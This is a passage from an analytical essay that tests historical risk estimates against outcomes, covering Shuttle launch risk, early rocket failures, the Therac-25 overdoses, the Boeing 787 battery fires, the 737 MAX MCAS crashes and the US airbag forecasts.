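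Air Force reviewers complained that the study had gathered failure data and then disregarded it, "apparently per sponsor direction". They thought the boosters' history suggested a failure rate of about one in a hundred. Jones doesn't name the reviewers, but the criticism fits what Robert Weatherwax did in 1983, when he reworked the Wiggins estimate, relying more on launch data. Two boosters that each fail once in a hundred launches would account for about 70% of the total risk he estimated, which was one in 35. NASA didn't adopt the higher figure. Its Johnson Space Center ran its own analysis, which put the probability of a booster failure at one in 100,000, and a booster failure later destroyed Challenger.

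Feynman also reported a historical count by the range safety officer, who was responsible for protecting the public during launches. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about one in 25. Feynman thought that one in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate a little below one in 100. The Shuttle had two boosters, so its risk from them would be twice as high. This record was enough to show that one in 100,000 was implausible, even without a fault tree.

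For the Shuttle's main engines, the estimates were just as far apart:

- NASA management put the chance of failure at one in 100,000.
- Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put it at one in 10,000.
- Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center put it at one in 300.
- An independent consultant put it at one or two in 100.

The engines never destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights. By the rule of three, their risk was below about one in 45 per flight, which rules out none of these estimates. If the consultant's upper figure was correct, the chance of such a record was about 7%. Someone who looked only at the engines could have concluded that management's estimate was right.

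### The estimates after Challenger

The 1995 and 1998 estimates look good in the table, but they were made after the Challenger accident, so later flights are a fairer test. One shuttle was lost in the 62 flights after the 1995 estimate, about twice the predicted rate. If that estimate was right, the chance of at least one loss was 38%. The same loss was the only one in the 42 flights after the 1998 estimate, between five and six times the predicted rate. If the 1998 estimate was right, the chance of at least one loss was 16%. Neither result is strong evidence that the estimate was wrong.

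The 1995 assessment looks weaker in its details. It covered only the engines, the boosters and three systems on the orbiter, the part that carried the crew. According to FlightGlobal, it found that the boosters and main engines accounted for 90% of the danger during ascent. Columbia was fatally damaged during ascent, but by foam from the external fuel tank, which the assessment did not cover.

After that accident, NASA's analysts added debris to the model. In the 2006 version, debris striking the orbiter during ascent was the largest single risk, at an estimated one loss in 250 flights (Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*). That is nearly as high as the 1998 estimate for all causes combined.

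By 2009 the total estimated risk of losing a Shuttle on a given flight was one in 85, with a 90% range from one in 59 to one in 123. Hamlin and colleagues say that this "highly agrees with flight history", since NASA had lost two Shuttles in 129 flights, or one in 65. This agreement is weak support for the model because its builders had used both accidents to decide what to include, and because the estimate was for the improved Shuttle of 2009, while most of the flights in the record used earlier, more dangerous versions.

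### Recalculating the risk of every flight

To estimate how dangerous the Shuttle had been at each stage of the programme, NASA analysts started with the latest risk model and undid one design change at a time. For example, when they removed the improved booster joints, they restored the old joints' high chance of a leak, as they understood it after Challenger. Once they had undone every change, the model described the Shuttle of April 1981.

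The estimated chance of losing the crew was one in 12 on the first flight. By the fifth flight it had risen to one in 10, where it stayed until Challenger. Repairs after that accident cut the risk to one in 17, and it had fallen to one in 38 by the late 1990s, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam. More foam then broke off and hit the orbiter, and the risk rose to one in 21. Later changes reduced it to one in 90 for the last flights.

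Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, stresses that the Shuttle's risk fell in steps rather than smoothly. The risk barely fell during the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and the big reductions came only after accidents had exposed those causes.

Some reports put the risk of the first flight at one in 9, a figure from an earlier account of the same work. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, cited a report in the newspaper Florida Today that gave one in 9 for each of the first nine flights and one in 10 for the next 16. The difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

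Adding up the recalculated risks in NASA's chart over all 135 flights gives between five and six expected losses, almost three times the actual two. If the values were right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of losing two Shuttles or fewer. The programme may have been lucky, or the analysts, who knew exactly how both accidents happened, may have overestimated the risk of the older versions. For the first 25 flights alone, the model implies about 2.4 losses against one actual loss, a difference that chance could easily explain.

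The retrospective figures also make Weatherwax's estimate look less accurate. His figure of one in 35 was close to the average for the whole programme, but NASA later calculated that the risk in 1983, when he made the estimate, was about one in 10, or 3.5 times as high. John Shannon, the Shuttle's programme manager, said of the true risk that "there was no way to know at the time". That is true of the exact figure, but Weatherwax and the range safety officer had both used ordinary launch records to get much closer to it than NASA's management did.

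### New rockets and proven parts

Launch vehicles fail far more often than reactors melt down, so their records provide more evidence about how often new systems fail. Benjamin and colleagues compiled the histories of 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Of the 75 launches that were among a system's first five, 21 (28%) failed, compared with about 7% of all 3,665 launches.

Few of these rockets had a risk assessment, so this comparison doesn't test any analyst's prediction. It shows that someone who assumed new rockets were as reliable as established ones would estimate a failure rate about four times too low for the first few launches. Five launches are too few to show this pattern for most individual rockets. About 30% of rockets with a true failure rate of 7% would fail at least once in five launches, so a rocket with one early failure may just be unlucky.

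Three families show how much the early record can vary.

| Rocket | Origin | Failures in first five launches | Failures in all launches to 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molniya/Soyuz | New Soviet design, built in extreme haste | 3 | 88 of 1,573 (6%) |
| Atlas | New American design, built under some time pressure | 3 | 39 of 297 (13%) |
| Delta | Developed from the earlier Thor rocket | 1 | 14 of 271 (5%) |

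Atlas failed in ten of its first 19 launches. Delta's first launch also failed, but its early record was much better, partly because its designers started with Thor and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Many of the faults had already appeared in Thor, which failed in five of its ten launches during its first year. An engineer who wants to predict how a new model will do needs to know how much of it has flown before.

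A long-run average can also mislead when a rocket's design changes but its name doesn't. *Reliability growth and the caveats of averaging* (2011) found that several failures of the American Centaur upper stage resulted from modifications to improve it or fit it to new launchers. Its apparent gradual improvement came from averaging the separate histories of each configuration. In the Shuttle's foam problem, too, a modification made a familiar vehicle more dangerous.

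### Known and underappreciated risks

If early risk is higher than analysts expect, some of it must be missing from their models. NASA calls this unknown and underappreciated risk, meaning risk from dangers that analysts didn't think of or whose size they misjudged. Benjamin and colleagues try to measure it by dividing total risk into two parts.

For the Shuttle, they asked what a careful analyst would have calculated in 1981, without knowing about the Challenger and Columbia accidents. They started with the retrospective estimate of one in 12 for the first flight. They then replaced the probabilities of the two scenarios that caused the accidents with the much lower ones NASA used at the end of the programme, one in 1,500 for a booster failure and one in 940 for debris during ascent. With everything else unchanged, the total fell to one in 42.

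By this calculation, the true risk of the first Shuttle flight was 3.5 times the known risk. The ratio was about five just before the Challenger accident and about three in 1997. Benjamin and colleagues use such ratios to propose safety margins for new systems.

They class the risks behind both accidents as underappreciated rather than unknown, and the earlier evidence supports this. Engineers knew that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints could fail in the cold, and that foam could damage the orbiter. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. Officials argued that they had "a safety factor of three", because a ring would fail only if the damage went three times as deep. Feynman objected that the rings weren't designed to erode at all, so any erosion showed that something was wrong. The officials' reasoning was recorded before the Challenger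 accident, so the evidence of their misjudgement doesn't depend on hindsight.

The ratios are less reliable, because the low probabilities that stand in for a 1981 analyst's opinion describe a later Shuttle. It had redesigned boosters and less loose foam, and its crews could inspect and repair the orbiter in space or wait for a rescue. Hamlin and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in debris risk after 2006 to those last three measures. An analyst in 1981 could not have counted on any of these changes, and might have given either a higher or a lower figure. NASA's analysts later gave booster failure a probability of one in 100,000, far below the one in 1,500 in the reconstruction.

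The reconstructed total of one in 42, which a careful analyst was supposed to have reached, proves little even though it is close to Weatherwax's one in 35. Weatherwax relied on launch records in which booster failures were prominent, while the reconstruction reaches its total by treating booster failures as almost negligible.

The risks were also sorted in hindsight, so the ratio depends on which accidents happened to occur as well as on how much the analysts had missed. Benjamin and colleagues moved two scenarios out of the known category because both had caused accidents. They left strikes by tiny meteoroids and orbital debris in that category, although tests after Columbia showed that the wing panels were weaker than NASA had thought. Without the new inspections and rescue plans, that discovery would roughly have doubled the estimated risk from such strikes. The danger was clearly underappreciated,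 but it hadn't killed anyone. If a strike had destroyed a third Shuttle, the same method would presumably have moved this scenario out of the known category too and produced a larger ratio.

The figures for the older rockets are weaker still. They put the initial total risk at about ten times the known risk for Molniya/Soyuz, three times for Atlas and about equal for Delta. Benjamin and colleagues had no risk assessments for these rockets, so they inferred the known risk from the failure curve, assuming that the failure rate fell steeply at first because risks nobody had understood were being removed. But some of those early failures may have come from dangers engineers knew about and accepted in order to launch sooner. The initial rates also depend on the method, and Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers got significantly different ones from the same data.

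Benjamin and colleagues attribute Three Mile Island and Chernobyl to unknown or underappreciated risks and Fukushima to known ones. That leaves one accident from known risks in about 15,000 reactor-years, which they call comparable to the predicted one in 20,000. But they admit that some people would call Fukushima's risks underappreciated too, and a count of zero would also be consistent with the prediction. If analysts can reclassify each accident after it happens, hardly any record could show that their estimate of the known risks was wrong. To separate known from unknown risks fairly, analysts need a list of scenarios and probabilities written down beforehand. Rasmussen's team left such a list, so anyone can check that the missing instruments at Three Mile Island were not on it.

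## How did estimates for the Therac-25, the 787 battery and the 737 MAX fare?

Investigators have also reviewed the makers' safety analyses for the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, the Boeing 787's battery and the software that moves the 737 MAX's horizontal stabilizer. They did so only because something had gone badly wrong, so these cases don't show how often such analyses fail (airliners as a class have done far better). But the investigations show in unusual detail how the makers arrived at their risk estimates.

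### The Therac-25 radiation machine

In March 1983 the government-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) drew up a fault tree for its new Therac-25, a machine that treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. In the tree, AECL assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ (one in 100 billion) to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ (one in 250 million) to "Computer selects wrong mode". *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that AECL justified neither number. The paper prints both without units, so it is unclear whether they are per hour, per treatment or per something else.

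Confusing the Therac-25's X-ray and electron modes could give a patient an enormous dose. To make X-rays, the machine fired electrons at a target and passed the X-rays through a metal cone that evened out the beam. The cone absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much electron current as electron treatment did. The target and cone sat on a turntable, along with the magnets that spread the beam for electron treatment. An overdose would occur if the high-current beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position.

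An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. One programmer had written the software over several years, starting from the code for an even older machine.

The fault tree left out mistakes in that code. AECL reasoned that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and stated that "any residual software errors are not included in the analysis." It also assumed that software doesn't wear out, and that computer errors come only from faulty components or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. The two probabilities therefore seem to describe the chance that a hardware fault would make the computer choose wrongly, and they may have been accurate for that much narrower event.

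AECL's testing could not have justified leaving the software out of the risk estimate. The company's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours and, when questioned, said this meant 2,700 hours of use. By the rule of three, even 2,700 hours without a fault would show only that faults occurred less often than about once in 900 hours.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the eleven machines AECL installed gave massive overdoses to at least six patients. The first two accidents were in Georgia and Ontario in the summer of 1985. A hospital in Yakima, Washington, had accidents that December and in January 1987, and a hospital in Tyler, Texas, had two within three weeks in spring 1986. A typical treatment dose was about 200 rads. The Georgia clinic's physicist later estimated that its patient received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000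 rads. In Ontario the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose", so the operator pressed the proceed key, and did so again each time it stopped. An AECL technician later put that patient's dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

The 1983 figures had no units, so nobody can calculate an exact error factor, but on any likely reading they were far too low as a guide to overdoses. Hospitals began using the Therac-25 in 1983, so the eleven machines could have run for at most about 400,000 hours by January 1987. If 4 × 10⁻⁹ was an hourly rate, the expected number of wrong-mode events in that time is 0.0016, and the six overdoses are 3,750 times that. If it was a rate per treatment, and every machine treated a patient every five minutes, day and night, the expected number is 0.019, and the six overdoses are still more than 300 times that.

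These comparisons assume every overdose was a wrong-mode event, which may not be true. Nobody investigated the Georgia accident carefully at the time. But the count of six overdoses is a minimum, because the law did not yet require hospitals to report accidents to manufacturers. A US government study found that the Food and Drug Administration knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals.

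AECL wrongly assumed that it could ignore the remaining software errors. The program let several tasks read and change the same stored data without properly coordinating them, so the result could depend on which task reached the data first. Programmers call this a race condition, and Leveson and Turner conclude that race conditions played an important part in the accidents. A race condition can occur without a broken component, so the fault tree did not include it.

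The Therac-20's software had related faults, but nobody recognised them until after the Therac-25 accidents, because the older machine's interlocks had prevented any injuries. Its safe record was therefore poor evidence that the software was safe. For the Therac-25, AECL kept some of that software and removed many of the interlocks.

### An improvement of "five orders of magnitude"

After the Ontario accident, AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. They suspected one of the small switches that signaled the turntable's position to the computer, and found that a single bad switch could produce an ambiguous signal. They redesigned the switch system to tolerate one bad switch and added a software check on the turntable's movement. AECL then told hospitals that its analysis of the hazard rate showed an improvement "by at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of at least 100,000.

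In the same period, AECL admitted to regulators that it could not be sure what had caused the accident. Calculating how much a repair has reduced the risk requires a correct diagnosis, and Leveson and Turner think this diagnosis was probably wrong. The machine's behaviour and the patient's injuries were much like those in a later accident at Yakima that investigators attributed to software.

Even if the old overdose rate was as high as in the summer of 1985, when there were two in three months, the 100,000-fold reduction AECL claimed would mean one overdose every 12,500 years. Four more patients received overdoses in the year and a half after the change. The first was at Yakima, on a machine that AECL had modified three months earlier. The calculation may have been sound for a failed switch, but AECL had presented it as an improvement in the whole system.

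AECL was also slow to accept that its machine was at fault. In February 1986 it told the Yakima hospital that the machine could not have caused an overdose and that there had been no other incidents. One operator involved in an overdose later testified that she had heard about "so many safety mechanisms" in training that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

AECL gave software a failure rate in a new safety analysis completed in 1988, after all six accidents. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, the company used 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one failure in 10,000 hours, for every kind of software event. At that rate, eleven machines running continuously would together have one software event about every five or six weeks. Dividing this rate by the 1983 figures would be meaningless because they had no units and excluded the programming errors that the new rate was meant to cover.

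AECL justified the new rate by citing the software's past performance, so the rate's rough agreement with the accident record is not evidence of successful prediction. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* also objects to using one rate for every type of software error, and compares this to giving every possible failure of a car the same probability. AECL's analysts acknowledged that their results depended on the rate they had chosen. They relied less on the number than on hardware, recommending interlocks independent of the computer for the two functions whose code they could not confidently vouch for.

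### The Boeing 787's battery

The Boeing 787 was the first large airliner expected to carry permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. If a battery cell overheats, its temperature and pressure can rise uncontrollably, which engineers call thermal runaway. The cell may then vent, releasing smoke and flammable liquid. Boeing estimated that venting would happen about once in 10 million flight hours, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014).

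Boeing estimated the risk of fire separately. It classed a battery fire as catastrophic, which meant allowing no more than one per billion flight hours. Its analysts concluded that overcharging was the only known way for a venting battery to catch fire, so Boeing required protections that would make overcharging that rare.

The estimate for venting in the 787 battery was based on industrial cells that had never flown. GS Yuasa, the Japanese battery maker, had about 14,000 large cells of a similar design in service and knew of no failures among them. *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (Japan Transport Safety Board, 2014) explains that the analysts used the Poisson distribution, at a 60% confidence level, to turn this record into a failure rate, then adjusted the rate for cell size.

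Boeing's estimate used 60% confidence, which replaces the three in the rule of three with 0.92. At the more usual level of 95%, the same data would have given a rate about 3.3 times as high. The battery would then have failed Boeing's own requirement, since the limit for smoke was one in 10 million, the same as the estimate.

The amount of data was less of a problem than whether the industrial cells were representative of cells on an aircraft. Each 787 battery has eight cells. Ignoring the adjustment for size, supporting a rate of one vent in 10 million battery-hours at 60% confidence takes about 73 million cell-hours without a failure. Fourteen thousand cells would reach that in a little over seven months of continuous use. GS Yuasa argued that a cell's failure rate depended mainly on its mechanical design and manufacture, and that the difference in chemistry would affect only what happened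 after a failure. But its analysis did not compare how the two types of cell were used or their operating conditions.

On 7 January 2013, a battery failed on a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, another failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, which made an emergency landing at Takamatsu, Japan. By then the fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. Aviation authorities grounded the aircraft, and Boeing modified the battery and put it in a steel enclosure that vents outside the aircraft. In January 2014, when the fleet had reached about 250,000 hours, a battery cell vented on a 787 parked at Narita, near Tokyo.

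| What counts | Flight hours | Events expected | Events observed | Times the predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venting, up to Takamatsu | 52,000 | 0.0052 | 2 | 385 |
| Venting, up to Narita | 250,000 | 0.025 | 3 | 120 |
| Fire, up to Takamatsu | 52,000 | 0.000052 | 1 | 19,000 |

The venting estimate was about as wrong as the one for the invented train door. If it had been right, the chance of two or more events by Takamatsu would have been about one in 74,000. The factor of 385 probably exaggerates the error, because the count stops at an incident. The factor of 120 rests on only three events, but even the low end of its 95% confidence interval is about 25 times the estimate. If Boeing meant its figure to apply to each battery rather than each aircraft, the error factors for venting should be halved, because every 787 carries two of these batteries.

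The longer record also combines two battery designs. The modified battery vented once in roughly 200,000 hours, about 50 times the predicted rate. If the original estimate had applied to it, the chance of a vent in that time would have been about 2%. Boeing's changes did limit the damage. At Narita, only one cell vented, the other seven kept producing a normal voltage, and the enclosure kept the liquid out of the cabin.

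There is less evidence about fire. In Boston a mechanic saw two flames at the battery's connector, but the Takamatsu battery was badly damaged without causing a fire. The error factor of 19,000 therefore depends on one small fire in a parked aircraft with no passengers on board. One firefighter had minor injuries, which is far less serious than the loss of an aircraft that the word "catastrophic" implies. The fire also does not show that Boeing misjudged how often the battery would overcharge, since the NTSB traced it to a short circuit inside a cell.

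Boeing knew about internal short circuits but assumed that the damage would stay within one cell. In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into one cell of a pre-production battery to cause an internal short circuit. The cell gave off smoke and its neighbours grew warmer, but none of the neighbouring cells vented and nothing caught fire. From this test and the industrial cells' record, Boeing concluded that an internal short circuit would at worst produce smoke that the aircraft's ventilation could handle. It then left the internal short-circuit test out of the certification programme.

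Unlike a battery on an aircraft, the one in the nail test had no wire connecting its case to electrical ground. The Japan Transport Safety Board thinks that at Takamatsu one cell overheated, swelled, melted the insulation around it and touched a metal bar, which completed a circuit through the grounded battery case. The large current produced electrical arcs, which helped spread the heat to the other cells. When investigators repeated the nail test, the battery went into thermal runaway with a ground wire but not without one. The fault tree that Boeing's contractor supplied did not include heat spreading between cells.

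Two battery incidents contradicted the assumption before the aircraft carried any passengers, but nobody reopened the analysis in response. Ladkin (2014), in *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, cites a battery fire at a supplier in November 2006, which investigators linked to an internal short circuit and overcharging, and a thermal runaway in another battery in July 2009. Boeing's safety assessment is dated September 2009, two months after the second incident.

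The one-cell assumption explains why the analysts missed a path to fire, but not why venting was so common, because a single cell is enough to count as a vent. They underestimated venting because they used the failure rate from the industrial cells. The cause of the short circuits is still uncertain. The NTSB found that GS Yuasa's production could leave metal debris and wrinkles inside a cell, which its inspections could not reliably detect. The Japanese investigators noted that all three failures happened in January and suspected the cold, but three events are too few to confirm this.

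### The 737 MAX before certification

The most important estimate for the Boeing 737 MAX was a judgement about severity. The aircraft's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and, in some conditions, tended to push its nose up when it was already at a steep angle to the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

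MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It read the angle of attack from a single sensor, and if the reading was too high, it moved the stabiliser to push the nose down for up to about ten seconds. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches. They could also turn off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser and move the stabiliser by hand.

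Boeing classed unintended activation of MCAS as "major", meaning it could reduce the pilots' control of the aircraft or add to their workload. This classification determined how rare the failure had to be. In the version of the guidance that the Japan Transport Safety Board reproduces, a major failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a catastrophic one once in a billion. Classing the failure as major instead of catastrophic therefore allowed it to happen 10,000 times as often.

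To reach this classification, Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions about what pilots would do in a real failure:

- they would readily recognise it and could counter it with the normal controls;
- they would not need exceptional skill or strength;
- they would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls;
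- they would follow the emergency procedure they had learned for a runaway stabiliser.

Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft. But the simulator tests moved the stabiliser without simulating the angle sensor fault that would set MCAS off. In a real aircraft, that fault would also shake the captain's control column and trigger warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

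The "major" classification depended almost entirely on the pilots' response, so an earlier simulator result should have worried Boeing. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and judged the outcome "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA expected pilots to recognise a runaway stabiliser and react within four seconds. Boeing mentioned the episode in at least six internal documents, but the committee's staff found no evidence that it had told the FAA. Michael Teal, the project's former chief engineer, told the staff he had always known that a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene.

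Investigators know of three flights on which a faulty sensor set off MCAS. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the crew countered it several times, noticed the pattern, switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. The next crew to fly that aircraft, on 29 October, countered more than 20 activations in six minutes but did not fully reverse the last few, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the motor, but the nose still tended to drop and they had to keep pulling back on the controls. The flight data suggest that they later switched the motor back on. MCAS then activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

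Unintended activation may have been no more common than the "major" classification allowed, which was one in 100,000 flight hours. The first MAX entered service in May 2017, and the fleet had grown to about 240 aircraft by the first crash and 387 by the second. If it grew steadily, it had accumulated roughly 285 aircraft-years by the second crash. Three activations would be within the limit if each aircraft averaged more than about three hours in the air a day, which is little for an airliner. Boeing's serious error was underestimating the consequences of an activation. Two of the three ended in a crash, so the failure belonged in the catastrophic category, where even one such event would have been far too many.

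The NTSB concluded that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed. It did not treat pilot behaviour as the whole explanation, and noted that simultaneous alarms can add to a crew's workload. The FAA was poorly placed to catch Boeing's mistake. The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the agency hadn't fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident, HSToday reported.

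### The FAA's forecast after the first crash

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to deal with a runaway stabiliser. It completed a risk analysis on 3 December. Because the analysis came after the first crash, it was not a pre-deployment estimate, but it can be tested against the second crash, which happened three months later.

The method multiplies the frequency of a fault by the chance that it leads to an accident, then estimates the resulting deaths. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that the FAA projected 15.4 fatal accidents and 2,921 deaths from MCAS over the life of the fleet if nothing changed. The FAA expected the fleet to reach 4,800 aircraft and assumed that 99 in 100 crews would respond correctly to an unintended activation. It also assumed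 that Boeing would have a permanent fix by July 2019. Boeing was more hopeful, and one of its officials had told American Airlines pilots in late November that the fix might take "six weeks-ish".

The projection of 15.4 crashes covered decades of flying by a much larger fleet than the one in service between the two crashes. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, they would accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, which gives a projected rate of about one crash in 9,400 aircraft-years. In the 132 days between the two crashes, the fleet averaged about 313 aircraft and accumulated about 113 aircraft-years. At that rate, the chance of a crash in that period would have been about 1.2%. Other readings of the projection give different figures.

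| How the 15.4 crashes are spread | Crashes expected between 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019 | Times too low, given one crash |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 aircraft, 40 years each | 0.009 | 110 |
| 4,800 aircraft, 30 years each | 0.012 | 83 |
| A fleet averaging 2,400 aircraft over 30 years | 0.024 | 41 |
| One crash every two years, whatever the fleet's size | 0.19 | 5 |

The last row uses the House committee staff's description of the projection, one fatal accident every two years. That rate is a fair average over 30 years, but it greatly overstates the risk the FAA had calculated for that winter, when the fleet was less than a tenth of its eventual size. The other rows are closer to that calculated risk. They make the second crash surprising, but one crash is too little evidence to estimate the size of the error.

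By the same arithmetic, when the FAA let the aircraft keep flying, it accepted about a 2.4% chance of another crash between the analysis and July 2019, assuming Boeing continued to deliver aircraft at the same pace. Each crash was projected to kill about 190 people, so the expected number of deaths was between four and five.

Running the calculation backwards can show which assumption failed. If one activation in 100 led to a crash, one crash in 9,400 aircraft-years implied one activation in about 94 aircraft-years. At that rate, about 1.2 activations should have occurred between the two crashes, and investigators know of one. The FAA's implied frequency for the fault therefore looks reasonable, and most of the error was probably in the assumption about pilots. This conclusion is less certain if other crews met the fault, dealt with it and never reported it.

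The FAA had reason to doubt its figure of one in 100. Two crews were already known to have faced the fault, and one had crashed. Neither had seen the FAA's order, so the agency could reasonably expect later crews to do better. But the figure could hold only if the order, a written reminder, worked extremely well, and FlightGlobal notes that it didn't mention MCAS.

Boeing later pointed out that its own analysis had agreed with the FAA's, but that is weak support if both used similar assumptions about pilots. An FAA representative told the Washington Examiner, in *'Clear from the beginning'*, that such analyses often overstate the danger of a crash. The FAA's analysis was probably far too optimistic, though the representative may be right about such analyses in general. Two days after the Ethiopian crash, an FAA engineer drafted a new analysis that put the fleet's risk at more than 13 times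 the agency's guideline, according to Sawt Beirut International's *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. The FAA grounded the aircraft the next day.

The basis for the one-in-100 figure is still unclear because the FAA declined to discuss the analysis with the National Academies panel that reviewed its method in *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that he once reached the same number for a different failure by asking several FAA pilots how often crews would respond wrongly. Their answers varied hugely, and he settled on one in 100 as a reasonable average.

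The panel recommended that the FAA measure how crews actually perform and test how much its results change when the inputs do. In the 2018 analysis, the projected number of crashes is proportional to the share of crews who fail. Half of the crews who had faced the fault by then had failed, and with that share the same calculation would have projected 770 crashes.

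## Did automatic safety devices save as many lives as predicted?

The FAA's forecast for the 737 MAX probably failed because the agency misjudged how pilots would respond to a fault. Forecasts for car safety devices also depend on assumptions about people, and cars crash often enough for researchers to test those forecasts against thousands of deaths. These are forecasts of lives saved, so an overly optimistic one is too high. Thompson, Segui‐Gomez and Graham (2002) observe in *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates* that researchers rarely check such figures once a rule is in force. They did so for the US airbag requirement.

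### The airbag forecasts

An airbag inflates when sensors detect a serious frontal crash, without any action by the occupant. In the 1970s few Americans wore seat belts, and US officials wanted a device that would protect those who didn't. *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt* (1982) records that Transportation Secretary William Coleman expected airbags in all cars to save over 12,000 lives a year. His successor, Brock Adams, told a Senate subcommittee that airbags or automatic seat belts would save at least 9,000 (*Statement of Brock Adams, Secretary of Transportation*, 1977). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, published the forecast behind the eventual rule in its *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984).

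NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2019) estimates that frontal airbags saved 2,790 people in 2017.

| Forecast | Share of people wearing belts | Lives saved a year | Times the 2017 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coleman, 1976 | not given | over 12,000 | 4.3 |
| Adams, 1977 | about 20% | at least 9,000 | 3.2 |
| NHTSA, 1984 | 12.5% | 4,410 to 8,960 | 1.6 to 3.2 |

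The number of lives airbags save each year is unlikely to reach the forecasts. All new cars had two airbags by 1997, and NHTSA (2008) estimated that airbags saved 2,788 lives in 2007. The comparison also makes the 1984 forecast look more accurate than it was, because that forecast covered only cars, while the later figures include light trucks. But the later figures are estimates too. NHTSA calculates them from the share of deaths it believes airbags prevent, so an error in that share would affect every year's total.

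### Why the airbag forecasts were too high

Thompson and colleagues took a 1997 model of the airbag's costs and benefits, based on real crashes, and replaced its inputs with the values officials had used in 1984. The old values made airbags look more cost-effective than they turned out to be, though the researchers still considered them a reasonable investment. They identified three main errors. Officials had overestimated how well airbags work and how many people would die or be hurt without them, and had underestimated how many would wear seat belts.

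Belt use matters because an airbag does much less for someone who is already wearing a belt. At the midpoints of NHTSA's 1984 ranges, airbags alone would save 300 of every 1,000 people who would die in crashes with neither device. If all 1,000 wore lap and shoulder belts, the belts alone would save 450 and adding airbags would save only 50 more.

If one person in eight wears a belt, as in the 1984 forecast, airbags save about 270 of the 1,000. Belt use rose from 14% in 1983–84 to 86% in 2012 (Kahane 2015, *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*), and at 86%, airbags save about 85. That change alone would cut the forecast by two-thirds, enough to explain the whole gap, but the real effect was probably smaller because people who don't wear belts are more likely to be in serious crashes.

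Belt use rose largely because states made it compulsory, which Adams had thought unlikely to happen everywhere. The 1984 rule may have helped. It would have dropped the requirement for automatic protection if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws, which gave opponents of airbags a reason to support such laws.

The estimates of how well airbags would work were based on little evidence. In 1977 NHTSA estimated that an airbag alone would prevent 40% of deaths, and by 1984 it had widened the range to between 20% and 40%. Most of the road data came from about 10,000 large General Motors cars, and by 1982 cars with airbags had covered a little over a billion miles. At the national average of 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, they would have had about 24 deaths without airbags. A 40% reduction would leave about 14 deaths and a 20% reduction about 19, and random variation could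 easily make those two outcomes impossible to tell apart. One much-cited comparison put deaths in severe frontal crashes at 4.0 per 1,000 people with airbags and 19.4 per 1,000 with no restraint, but the researchers inferred those rates from injury severity rather than counting deaths.

The third error was in estimating how many deaths there would be to prevent. Adams cited a projection that, without new safety measures, road deaths would rise from 46,000 a year to 66,670 by 1990. Kahane reported that the death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks instead fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012, with 21,696 deaths in 2012.

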